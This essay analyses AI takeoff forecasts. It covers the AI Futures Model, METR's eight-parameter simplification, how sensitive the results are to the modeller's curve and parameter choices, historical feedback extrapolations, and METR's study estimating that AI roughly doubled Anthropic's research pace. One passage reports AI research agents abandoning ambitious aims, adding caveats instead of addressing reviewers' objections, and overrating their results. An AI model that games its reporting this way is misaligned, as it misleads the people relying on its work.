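The agreement weakens one possible objection to the earlier models, that their forecast depended on extrapolating the time horizon with a particular curve. The forecast stays the same without the time horizon.

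But it is much weaker than agreement between independent measurements. Each method has at least one input that nobody can observe, namely the horizon, uplift or revenue at which an AC arrives. Kokotajlo chose his own values for all three. Someone who already expects an AC in about 2028 will tend to find values plausible if they fit that date, even without doing the arithmetic. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased in this way. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland did see the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

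The three methods also use the same compute forecasts and the same equations for software progress, so an error in either would move all three dates together. Their evidence overlaps too. Coding is one of the main things customers pay AI companies for, so revenue and uplift both partly reflect success at coding. If AI were excellent at writing code it can test but poor at the rest of a programmer's job, revenue and benchmark horizons could both keep rising without an AC arriving.

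The forecasters had the same three methods and the same evidence, but their final median dates for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Some of the difference comes from adjustments they made outside the model, so a better test would be to have people with very different expectations each set the inputs for one method, without seeing the others' choices, and then compare the dates.

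### Research taste

After the AC, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on research taste, for which there is the least evidence. The model uses estimates of how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and of how quickly AI's taste improves. Companies don't publish records of which researchers chose which experiments and how those turned out, so the first estimate comes mainly from people's impressions. The second was originally based on an analogy with other kinds of task.

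The unpublished test behind Lifland's August revision came from P-Zero Research, a new organisation. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on the organisation's tasks in preliminary results. He took this as a sign that the AC could be closer than he had thought, since AI might well reach human-level coding by the time it has human-level taste. Outsiders couldn't yet examine the tasks or find out who the experts were.

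The tasks also had verifiable answers. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview against human researchers likewise concerned single decisions. A researcher must make many decisions in a row, often without learning for weeks whether the early ones were right.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test this longer process. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for the papers' main research questions. It then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

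The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. They finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

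Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the failures, such as ignoring explicit instructions about time and length, have little to do with taste. Still, the pattern fits Greenblatt's experience that AIs often make poor choices and overrate their results. He thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to do tasks. One explanation he considers is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, where he thinks progress may be two or three times slower than in AI overall.

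The model is very sensitive to how fast research taste improves. With Lifland's August estimates and the December value for how fast ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 1.07 times as long as the one before. If taste improved at half the speed he assumes, each doubling would take about 2.3 times as long as the one before, and progress without new chips would slow down abruptly.

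OpenAI's researchers also report that AI lacks taste, though some see signs of change. According to Infobae, they credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

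## How far do the results depend on the modeller's choices?

In its February 2026 note, METR reported that changing a single setting in the AI Futures Model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. The setting determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, harder, or just as hard.

Kokotajlo ran a similar test with his own settings for the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. With his preferred superexponential curve, the model projected the AC for 2029. Changing only the curve, to an exponential, moved the date to 2034. An exponential with a doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, gave 2030.

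The size of the effect depends on the other settings. Lifland's December settings required a horizon of 125 years of human work for an AC, according to a reader's exchange with the AI Futures Project. Such a high requirement adds little time on a steeply superexponential curve, but on an exponential one every doubling takes equally long. Lowering the requirement from 125 years to one month removes ten and a half doublings, or three and a half years if each takes four months. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other settings fixed, since people who expect an exponential curve interpret horizons differently and may think a shorter one is enough.

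A slower path is also delayed further because the model assumes that growth in chips and staff will slow. Suppose an AC is 16 doublings away and the first takes five months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the AC arrives after 41 months. If every doubling takes five months, it arrives after 80. Now suppose that, after four years, a chip shortage makes each doubling take twice as long. The first path has already finished by then, but the second now takes 112 months, so the gap between them grows from just over three years to almost six.

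### Why can't past data choose the curve?

Exponential and superexponential curves are hard to tell apart until shortly before they diverge. The table starts from an AI with a 12-hour horizon, which is assumed to double over the next four months.

| Time from now | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 2 years | 770 hours | 5,000 hours |
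| 3 years | 6,100 hours | 45 million hours |
| 40 months | 12,300 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the two horizons differ by a factor of 1.3. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, wider than even the two-year gap in the table. Combining measurements of many AIs reduces the uncertainty, but METR tests them on much the same tasks, so some errors are shared and don't average out.

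By the time the curves have clearly separated, METR would need tasks that take people months or years. Kokotajlo pointed out that such tasks become exponentially more expensive to build and time. He worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, when forecasters would most need to know whether the curve was bending upwards.

METR has measured faster doublings in time horizons since 2024, which could be the start of a superexponential curve. Kokotajlo leaned against this explanation for two reasons. Other benchmarks sped up too, and nobody has a theory that those should be superexponential. Companies also began using far more compute for reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep increasing it at the same pace once it makes up most of their training compute. If this caused the speed-up, growth should fall back towards its long-run average. He still thought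 it plausible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was the "ominous uptick" that the superexponential theory predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite. The same measurements are therefore compatible with growth that slows, holds steady or accelerates without limit.

When the data can't show whether the curve is superexponential, modellers have to rely on theory. The usual argument for a superexponential curve is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A physicist commenting on the December post disputed this, arguing that a software engineer might do about ten years of actual programming in a 40-year career, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. It can keep improving at the same steady rate afterwards, as chess programs have done since they overtook the best players. Its horizon may pass 1,000 years and still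 be finite.

The AI Futures Project replied with a toy model in which a worker's results rise in a straight line with the time spent. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but gains less from each extra hour than a person does. The person eventually catches up, at:

horizon = AI's head start / (person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

Suppose an AI starts 10 points ahead of a person who gains 10 points an hour. If the AI gains 5 points an hour, the person catches up after two hours, so the AI's horizon is two hours. Raising the AI's gain to 7.5 points an hour makes the horizon four hours, and raising it to 8.75 makes it eight. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as much improvement as the one before, and if the AI gains 10 points an hour, the person never catches up.

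The physicist answered that real work doesn't follow straight lines. Extra time usually brings smaller gains and eventually none, for people as well as AIs. This makes the toy model a less reliable guide to when the curve bends and how sharply, but it doesn't undermine the model's main idea. If AIs become as good as people at using extra time, horizons should at some point grow faster than exponentially. The forecast depends on when that happens, which the argument doesn't establish.

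Superexponential growth may also start at different times for different kinds of work. Redwood Research argues that it should start at a lower level of general ability on software tasks that are easy to check, because an AI can more easily notice its mistakes there and recover from them. A single setting for all coding would then average over several curves.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project listed this dispute among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons. Its forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, for which they think the choice between curves matters much less. But they still have to choose a shape for the automation curve. Theirs rises past 100%, so AI eventually does every coding task, whereas METR's never reaches 100%.

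### Eight parameters instead of 33

METR's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln H)))

The first equation is the growth law for ideas, with research input written out in full. S is software efficiency, L is human research staff, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The equation divides L by 1 − f because people work only on the remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ represent diminishing returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

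In the second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress leads to automation.

The value of v strongly affects how long automation takes. METR draws 1/v from a range of 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million times as much if it is 4.2. METR's starting assumptions are that software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, the increase would take 2.7 years at the low value of 1/v and 7.5 years at the high value.

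The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. By 2035, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output. METR found that neither slow automation nor steeply rising difficulty alone would usually delay 99% automation beyond 2036. For example, setting β to 0.9 gave a date of 2034.

The date depends surprisingly little on how much labour matters relative to compute, because both grow quickly. Compute contributes more to progress than labour does. With α at about 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. In the model, very powerful AI can therefore arrive in the 2030s without a dramatic feedback loop, as long as companies keep adding chips.

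METR chose several assumptions to be conservative: that AI never fully automates research, that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and that automation can't by itself grow superexponentially. The model also leaves out the wider economy and doesn't include research taste as a separate skill. Without that skill, it can't represent the later part of takeoff, so METR offers it only as a model of timelines.

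### Is the simpler model better?

Readers can follow the smaller model's two equations and see that the date depends mostly on β and v. METR found the larger model hard to understand, and warned that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and easier to overfit. The larger model has 33 parameters and there are only a few years of relevant data, so many combinations of values will fit the past equally well.

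A model that leaves out a parameter still makes an assumption about it. The AI Futures Model has a setting for how far one coding task can substitute for another. METR's model fixes this at zero in its equations, so a user can't vary it without rewriting them. Its runs can look more consistent simply because fewer parameters can vary.

Simple models are no more likely to be true than complex ones. When several models fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, but there is little evidence that the world itself is simple. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made this point in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994).

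METR takes its result as a sign that the conclusions of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification. This is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on any one of the 25 parameters METR's simpler model omits. But the two models share the growth law and an S-shaped automation curve, and METR chose its compute path after 2030 to approximate the larger model's. METR describes its parameter values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other timelines models and from asking around. It also couldn't backtest its model, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

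METR suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. A wall here means something like slower growth in compute and staff from around 2030, with no breakthroughs in AI design and no new ways to turn spending into better AI. Many sceptics expect those conditions, so the exception covers much of the disagreement.

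### What does a Monte Carlo spread cover?

The width of the range of dates from a Monte Carlo simulation depends on the distributions the forecaster chose.

METR uses triangular distributions, which have a peak and fall to zero at both ends. For β, the ends are 0.3 and 1, so no run uses a value outside that range. The AI Futures Model's December median for β was 0.315. That isn't strictly comparable with METR's values, because METR's measure of research leaves out taste, but it is close to METR's minimum, where the distribution has hardly any weight.

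Epoch AI's interactive website *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* shows the effect of such choices by presenting two Monte Carlo analyses of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The second, labelled "aggressive", differs from the first only in its distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. Anyone quoting a probability from the model therefore has to say which guess about compute it is based on.

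Assumptions about how parameters vary together also matter. METR draws its parameters independently. Suppose uncertainty about each of eight parameters contributes a standard deviation of one year to the predicted date, and the effects add up. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total standard deviation is 2.8 years. It rises to 6 years if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to 8 if all the errors are perfectly correlated. Some correlation seems likely, because a person who overestimates how fast AI automates one kind of work may overestimate others too. The AI Futures Project links some of its parameters, but had to choose the strength of the link by judgement.

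More data won't necessarily narrow the range of dates. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should, on average, make the date more certain. However, evidence for later dates could widen the range. Compute and staff grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress an AC requires covers more years.

The equations are also least reliable at the late end of the range. In December, the forecasters endorsed a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's horizon data began in 2019, so this rule supports extrapolating them until about 2032, but the model's 90th percentile with Lifland's settings was 2062. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the longer the model runs, the more likely it is to diverge from reality.

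### When the equations are wrong

Changing the distributions doesn't correct for something the equations leave out, such as training runs in the December version. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

Scientists in other fields have dealt with the same problem for decades. Oreskes and her co-authors examined models of the earth, such as those that predict how radioactive waste might spread from an underground store. They argued that nobody can prove such a model true, because influences that the modeller left out or couldn't measure can always affect the real system. A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong, and a prediction may succeed only because two errors cancelled out. They thought successful predictions could still support a model, but that models were mainly useful for guiding further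 study.

An AI company is an open system too, because its progress depends on investors, governments, chip factories and discoveries that nobody has made yet. A model's fit to past data is also weaker evidence when modellers have adjusted the model to produce that fit. The AI Futures Project sets its automation curve to reproduce its own estimate of today's coding uplift, so agreement with that estimate doesn't test the model.

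*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith, 2014) examines how small errors in a model's equations affect its probabilities. In its example, a forecaster predicts the number of fish in a pond with an equation that is very nearly right. The forecaster is unsure of the starting number, so they run the model from many possible ones, just as a takeoff modeller draws many parameter values. The resulting probabilities are good for a short time. Later, the model gives high probability to numbers that are very unlikely, and a forecaster who offers bets at the model's odds goes broke. Adding more runs doesn't help, because every run uses the same slightly wrong equation.

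Other philosophers, including Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin, have disputed how far this result applies beyond examples of that kind. The fish equation is chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until the outcome looks random. Takeoff models are smoother, so a small error in them usually shifts the date by a limited amount. But they have a threshold, where successive doublings neither speed up nor slow down. Near that threshold, a small change in one exponent determines whether progress accelerates without new chips. An error in the equations that hardly moves the median date for an AC could therefore greatly change the probability of a one-year takeoff.

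In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck argued that models combining the climate with the economy were close to useless for policy. He said that modellers chose some inputs more or less arbitrarily, such as how much weight to give future generations, and that these choices had huge effects on the results. He also said that the equations for the damage from extreme warming had no basis in theory or data. Worst of all, in his view, the models created an illusion of knowledge and precision.

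Much of Pindyck's criticism of climate models also applies to takeoff models. GATE's planner requires an assumption about how much future consumption matters relative to consumption today. The AI Futures Model's formula for research taste far above human level, like the climate models' equations for extreme warming, covers conditions that nobody has observed. Takeoff modellers are more open than the climate modellers Pindyck criticised about which numbers they guessed, and they let readers change them, but a median of "January 2029" still looks far more precise than the guesses behind it.

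Pindyck suggested making rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The AI Futures Project also makes such estimates. It finds the equations useful partly because they show which considerations matter most, and a model can do this even if the dates it predicts are wrong.

### Two earlier extrapolations of feedback

Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who in 1960 calculated that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026, used this equation:

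population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population supports itself better and grows faster. The table compares the equation with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
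| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For three decades, the real population exceeded the equation's prediction. The prediction was still slightly too low in 1990, even though the growth rate had been falling since the 1960s. People were having fewer children, so greater prosperity no longer led to faster population growth, but the population totals did not yet show that this feedback loop had broken.

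David Roodman (2020) applied a similar idea to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy. He fitted a superexponential equation to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. The equation includes random shocks, so it gives a range of futures instead of a single date. The shocks also let him check how surprising each new observation was. The median date for infinite output was 2047.

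Roodman saw the result as a sign that the economy's long-run growth is unstable, and didn't expect output to become infinite. He showed that similar equations can also produce a collapse if growth uses up natural resources. Growth in recent decades was slower than his model would have predicted. The case for acceleration also depends partly on the oldest figures, which are rough reconstructions.

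AI takeoff models have some advantages over both of these. They represent specific steps, such as writing code and running experiments, and usually extrapolate over years instead of centuries. Researchers can also measure some of the steps separately, which is important because the total can stay on its predicted path long after one link in the loop has changed, as the population example shows. A benchmark score that keeps rising on schedule is therefore weak evidence that AI's contribution to research is growing as the model assumes.

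### Adjusting the results by judgement

Most modellers don't fully believe their own output. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* extrapolates trends in compute and algorithms, and gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch warns that this only illustrates what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, and isn't its modellers' all-things-considered view.

The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's results and its forecasters' adjusted estimates. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo left his median unchanged but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050. He intuitively favoured an earlier date than the model's, but mostly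 deferred to the model.

Halstead's adjustments in August 2026 show more clearly how a forecaster can allow for errors in the equations. The model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to get the same result is to give the model a weight of 80% and a slower alternative the other 20%. If the alternative has a 20% chance of an AC by 2030 and 40% by 2035, then:

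- **By 2030:** 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- **By 2035:** 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

He also capped the length of each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. To allow for unknown delays, he gave each takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. These rules are crude, but they adjust for outcomes that the equations make too rare or too common.

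When a forecaster knows that a model leaves something out, adjusting its output is better than publishing it unchanged. Lifland's experience with the *AI 2027* models also supports adjusting. He moved their dates later and afterwards concluded that he had been right to do so. But nobody had built a superhuman coder by then, so he was judging by a newer model and his revised opinions. One adjustment in a plausible direction doesn't show that he can reliably tell how wrong a model is.

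The adjustments also show how loosely the models constrain the forecasts. Lifland's December change made his median about a year and a half later. Within three months, according to the AI Futures Project, his forecast had become earlier by a similar amount. To judge what the equations contribute, readers therefore need the model's output and the adjusted forecast, the reasons they differ, and eventually a record of which was closer to the actual date.

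## How have the forecasts fared?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected all of their milestones to be in the future, so nobody could score the dates yet. But readers can check how far the forecasters have moved those dates and whether AI has progressed at the pace they expected.

### Later, then earlier

The group has changed its main milestone twice since publishing *AI 2027*, so only dates for the same milestone are comparable.

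| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | General AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | General AI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC), a new milestone | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a later milestone than AC | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
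| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 delay in the forecast came mostly from rebuilding the model. Kokotajlo also thought at the time that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

Four months later, the AI Futures Project reversed much of that delay. METR had revised its task set and found a faster trend in time horizons, and new AI models kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, lowering this requirement brings the AC about six months closer.

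A reader of the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* asked whether the group's estimates would swing with every new data point. Estimates should change somewhat with new data, but forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they are reacting too slowly. The group has moved its dates earlier three times in a row since December 2025, but three revisions are too few to show a bias, especially since one burst of progress could explain them all.

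The size of the latest revision is more striking. Lifland and colleagues report that in August, Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. By November, he expected the harder SAR milestone in 2027. His August range included the new date, but after three months of evidence, he had moved his median close to the early end of that range.

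### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

The forecasters have also compared events with the timetable in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 they estimated that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they put it at 70 to 90%. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Stretching those 23 months to fit a pace of 65% moves the date to March 2028, while a pace of 70 to 90% gives a date between May 2027 and January 2028.

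Using the grades this way assumes that if progress starts slowly, it will stay equally slow. But in the scenario, most of the acceleration comes late, once AI is doing much of the research. If AI helped researchers less than expected, early benchmark scores could stay near the timetable even though the later speed-up never happened.

The grade depends a lot on what the graders measure. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the help AI gives to research, was at 17% of the predicted level when the overall score was 65%. Revenue was at 80%, and the score mostly reflected measures such as benchmark results and data centre construction. For example, if four measures stood at 80% and uplift at 17%, the equally weighted average would be 67%, but giving uplift half the weight would lower it to 49%. There is a good case for weighting uplift heavily when grading a takeoff forecast, since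 the feedback loop depends on it.

One of the AI Futures authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at frontier companies other than Google grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so that shift would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster than before.

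By November, uplift (AI's effect on the pace of progress) had gone from the scenario's worst measure to one of its best. The forecasters now estimated that it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The two grades may be based on different definitions of uplift, but most of the change came from one new source.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that source on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself.

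Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures on code production and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of this access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

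The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR measured by comparing growth before and after October 2025. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote the simpler claim that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR, which also used non-public evidence, judged that progress had roughly doubled, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

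Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October according to The Indian Express, noticeably affected METR's estimate. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The results from the public models alone could still be explained by a single step up at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace.

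The philosopher Toby Ord still finds that reading plausible. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Luisa Rodriguez explains his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company's compute can grow at its usual average rate and still reach a new model in one large step. If an index normally gains 15 points a year, a single extra jump of 6 points makes that year's progress look 1.4 times as fast.

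The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark line wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. These checks guard against a fluke in the choice of data, but changing the formula for the trend doesn't remove a real jump. The best test would be more models from after Mythos, whose scores should rise at the old rate again if the jump was a one-off.

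Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists reasons the figure could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, because causes other than AI may have contributed more, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently, and because the index has at times understated gains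 in real-world usefulness. The bias towards easily checked tasks matters most for forecasts of full automation, because the index contains little messy work without a clear right answer, which is the part of research that AI does worst.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their own areas, and the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

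Timing alone is weak evidence because companies change many things at once. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It also reports that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, with only early signs of AI doing research on its own.

The public can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it from METR's report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the redacted material. METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence even with full access to it. The team initially thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected.

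Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

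That policy sets a threshold of two years of progress in one year. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The filing supports METR's figure of about two but doesn't show how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

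### From 1.9 to 1.7

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives much the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a speed-up of 1.72. Splitting the acceleration into factors that multiply gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

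The result varies a lot across the range METR considers plausible. The table uses the additive method and shows the result if AI caused only half of the acceleration.

| Total acceleration | Source of the figure | Speed-up from AI if it caused 80% | If it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | Ord's reading of the benchmarks | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | METR's benchmark estimate | 1.72 | 1.45 |
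| 3 | High end of METR's range | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Under Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress requires algorithmic research to go about 2.05 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of about 3.7 if experiment compute stays the same. METR's result therefore implies a labour uplift close to the fourfold one that Greenblatt had rejected in April in a Redwood Research post, where he wrote that such an uplift would radically shorten his timelines.

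The August version of the AI Futures Model gave a speed-up this large very little probability. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026.

The equations in the December version help explain why. Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift was 2. If coding and compute have equal weight, doubling coding labour lets the company run only about 1.2 times as many experiments, which makes overall progress roughly 1.1 times as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast through coding alone, AI would have to multiply coding labour by about 21, close to the 20 that Kokotajlo had guessed for coding uplift when the AC arrived. In the model, then, a 1.7-fold speed-up normally means that coding is almost fully automated, unless AI already contributes a good deal to choosing experiments.

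### Keeping the runs that match

For their new forecast, Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model with the same parameter ranges and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution matched the estimate from METR's report. In those runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027, three months after they published the update.

Filtering changes the parameters indirectly. A run with slow improvement in research taste, or a high compute requirement for the AC, rarely reaches 1.7 by November 2026, so the filter removes most such runs. The remaining runs tend to have AI that is already good at research. In the median remaining run, AI matches the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

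The forecasters then required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, and the predicted dates became later because this removed many runs that rose more steeply to 1.7 in November. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already fast, since the gain (the speed-up minus 1) grows from 0.2 to 0.7 and doubles about every 3.3 months. But in a run that stood at only 1.1 in May, the gain doubles every 2.1 months and will keep growing faster afterwards.

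The forecast therefore depends on AI's contribution in both May and November, and the benchmark trend can't establish both. METR's estimate describes a single change of slope around October 2025. If total progress ran at 1.9 times its old rate throughout the following year, a contribution of 1.2 from AI in May accounts for only about 22% of the extra progress. By November the share has to be 80%, so other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. This could have happened, and METR thinks AI's share rose over the year, but the steep growth in AI's contribution comes from judgements about causes rather than from the measured trend.

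### The simpler extrapolations

The forecasters also used several methods that don't rely on the full model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic's AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
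| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The taste extrapolation needs no further acceleration. Its logic can be roughly reproduced with the December settings, in which AI needs about 7.6 doublings of effective compute to get from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. At METR's historical estimate of 13-fold growth a year, this takes 25 months. At 1.9 times that pace it takes 13 months, so an AI with median taste in November 2026 would match the best researcher in December 2027. The forecasters get July or September, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the calculation's parameters. Either way, the date depends on how good AI's taste is now, which nobody has measured well.

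The staff-reported uplift gives the latest date. Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, about double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. An exponential curve through such figures reaches SAR in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too cautious because it leaves out further help from automation, but they accept that staff may exaggerate.

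According to Anthropic's automation data, its AI did almost none of the research work from end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. Extending that trend gives SAR in late 2027. Doing so is risky because the tasks AI takes over first are probably the easier ones, so a company could automate 90% of tasks quickly and then spend years on the rest.

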